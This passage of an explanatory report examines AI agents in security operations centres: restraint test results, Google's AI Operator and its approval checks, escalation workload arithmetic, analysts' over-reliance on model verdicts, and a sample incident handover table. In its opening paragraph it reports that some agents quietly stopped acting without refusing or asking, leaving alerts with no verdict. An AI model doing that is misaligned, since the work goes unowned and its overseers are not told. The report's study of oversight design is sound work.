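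Some agents also stopped without telling anyone. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back, they avoided the harmful action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. In a SOC, this could leave an alert with no verdict and nobody working on it. A deadline with a default action would catch such cases.

Models that were better at the tasks were not better at restraint. If anything, a model that completed the version of a task that called for action was slightly less likely to hold back on the version that called for restraint, with an average correlation of −0.10. However, holding back was always right in half of the test's tasks, whereas doing nothing during a real attack can be the most harmful choice.

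Google also uses a separate control system to check the agent's proposed changes. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain, AI Operator sends each change to this system, which simulates it, confirms that it relates to an open incident and checks for conflicts with other actions under way. If the risk looks unusually high, the system asks an engineer for approval, even for a kind of change that the agent may normally make alone. Engineers can also halt all agent actions at once.

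### The cost of escalating too much

Human approval only helps if people have time to consider each case. Take a company with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attack-related, and an agent with AIDA's error rates: 7 of 225 attack alerts missed (3.1%) and 12 of 1,022 harmless ones escalated (about 1.2%). The daily escalations would be:

- real attacks: 10 × 218/225 ≈ 9.7
- false alarms: 9,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 117

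Analysts would receive about 127 alerts, of which one in 13 would be real. In AIDA's own test, with the same error rates, 95% of the escalated alerts were real because attacks made up 18% of the sample. If attacks made up 0.01% of alerts, the rate Ndichu and colleagues cite from a real organisation, one escalated alert in about 122 would be real.

If each review takes 15 minutes, 127 alerts require about 32 hours of work, or four analysts for a full shift. A more cautious agent that misses only 1% of attacks but escalates 5% of harmless alerts would send about 509 alerts a day, enough for 16 analysts. With the earlier costs of 100 units for a missed attack and 2 for a review, catching another 0.21 attacks a day saves 21 units, but the extra reviews cost about 764. The cautious agent would be the better choice only if a missed attack cost more than about 1,800 reviews.

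Those figures assume that analysts recognise every attack they review. If they dismissed one real attack in ten after seeing so many false alarms, they would miss 0.97 a day, about three times as many as the agent. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly by a decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift.

Teams can reduce the load by combining related alerts into one case, and they can choose what to review first. NIST suggests ranking incidents by factors such as the system's importance, the stage of the attack and how easily the organisation could recover, and advises against handling them in order of arrival.

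### How an early verdict affects the reviewer

When an agent escalates an alert, the analyst usually receives the agent's opinion with it. Thurner and colleagues asked 25 participants from 17 organisations to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Excessive reliance on the model's output received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could cause an analyst to miss an attack. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output.

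They blamed human factors more than the technology. Under time pressure, analysts accept a model's answer as a shortcut, and tired or inexperienced analysts are less likely to question it. Sharing a decision with a model can also make an analyst feel less responsible for it. One manager described how checking might gradually stop. The tool works well, so someone skips one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it.

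Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But more false alarms could make those checks worse, because they would add to the time pressure that participants blamed for poor checking. Many participants wanted the model to give its reasons and sources, while others pointed out that a model can produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and record what staff believe, not how often they accept wrong verdicts. The researchers themselves added the item "excessive reliance" to the list, which may have made it more prominent. They propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. In medicine, Kämmer's trial offers some controlled evidence, since incomplete lists of diagnoses made students more confident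 but no more accurate.

Early suggestions can also help. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in controlled comparisons across Google's incidents, engineers restored service 10% faster on average when they received one AI-generated lead with steps for verifying it. This result does not show how often engineers followed a wrong lead, or whether they found the true cause.

A security team could use past attacks to measure how a mistaken "harmless" verdict affects its own analysts. It would give some analysts the evidence with the verdict attached, and others the same evidence without it. If the first group dismissed 30% of the attacks and the second 10%, the verdict would have caused roughly two-thirds of the first group's misses.

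### What a handover should contain

When AI Operator escalates an incident, it posts its full investigation history so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. A long history on its own is hard to use at three in the morning, and a busy engineer may read only the verdict. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's SRE book, recommends a shared document with the most important information at the top. NIST's list of what to record about an incident includes a summary, the signs of attack, the next steps, and the status and expected timing of each action.

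For the night-time login, the handover might look like this:

| Item | Entry at 2:46 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Keep the account suspended or restore it, before a backup job needs it at 4:00 |
| What happened | The account logged in at 2:40 and listed all administrators |
| Action taken | Account suspended at 2:45; an analyst can restore it in the user directory |
| Evidence found | The file server's complete job list has no matching script |
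| Empty searches | No files copied on the file server from 2:40 to 2:45; other servers not searched |
| Failed searches | The lookup of the login address timed out twice |
| Explanations still open | Stolen password, script started from another server, faulty rule |
| Most useful next check | Telephone the administrator, because a thief might read email |
| Reopen after closing if | The account logs in from a new address or the missing login record shows one |
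| Provisional verdict | Unresolved; a stolen password remains possible |

Each entry should link to the search or record behind it. The verdict comes last so the analyst sees the evidence and its gaps first. This order would need testing, but it has the same purpose as hiding the reporter's theory from most of the mining-truck analysts.

Google also calls for a clear, live handoff. For an agent, this means a named person has to accept the case. If nobody does within a few minutes, the software should call the next person on the list and leave the account suspended.
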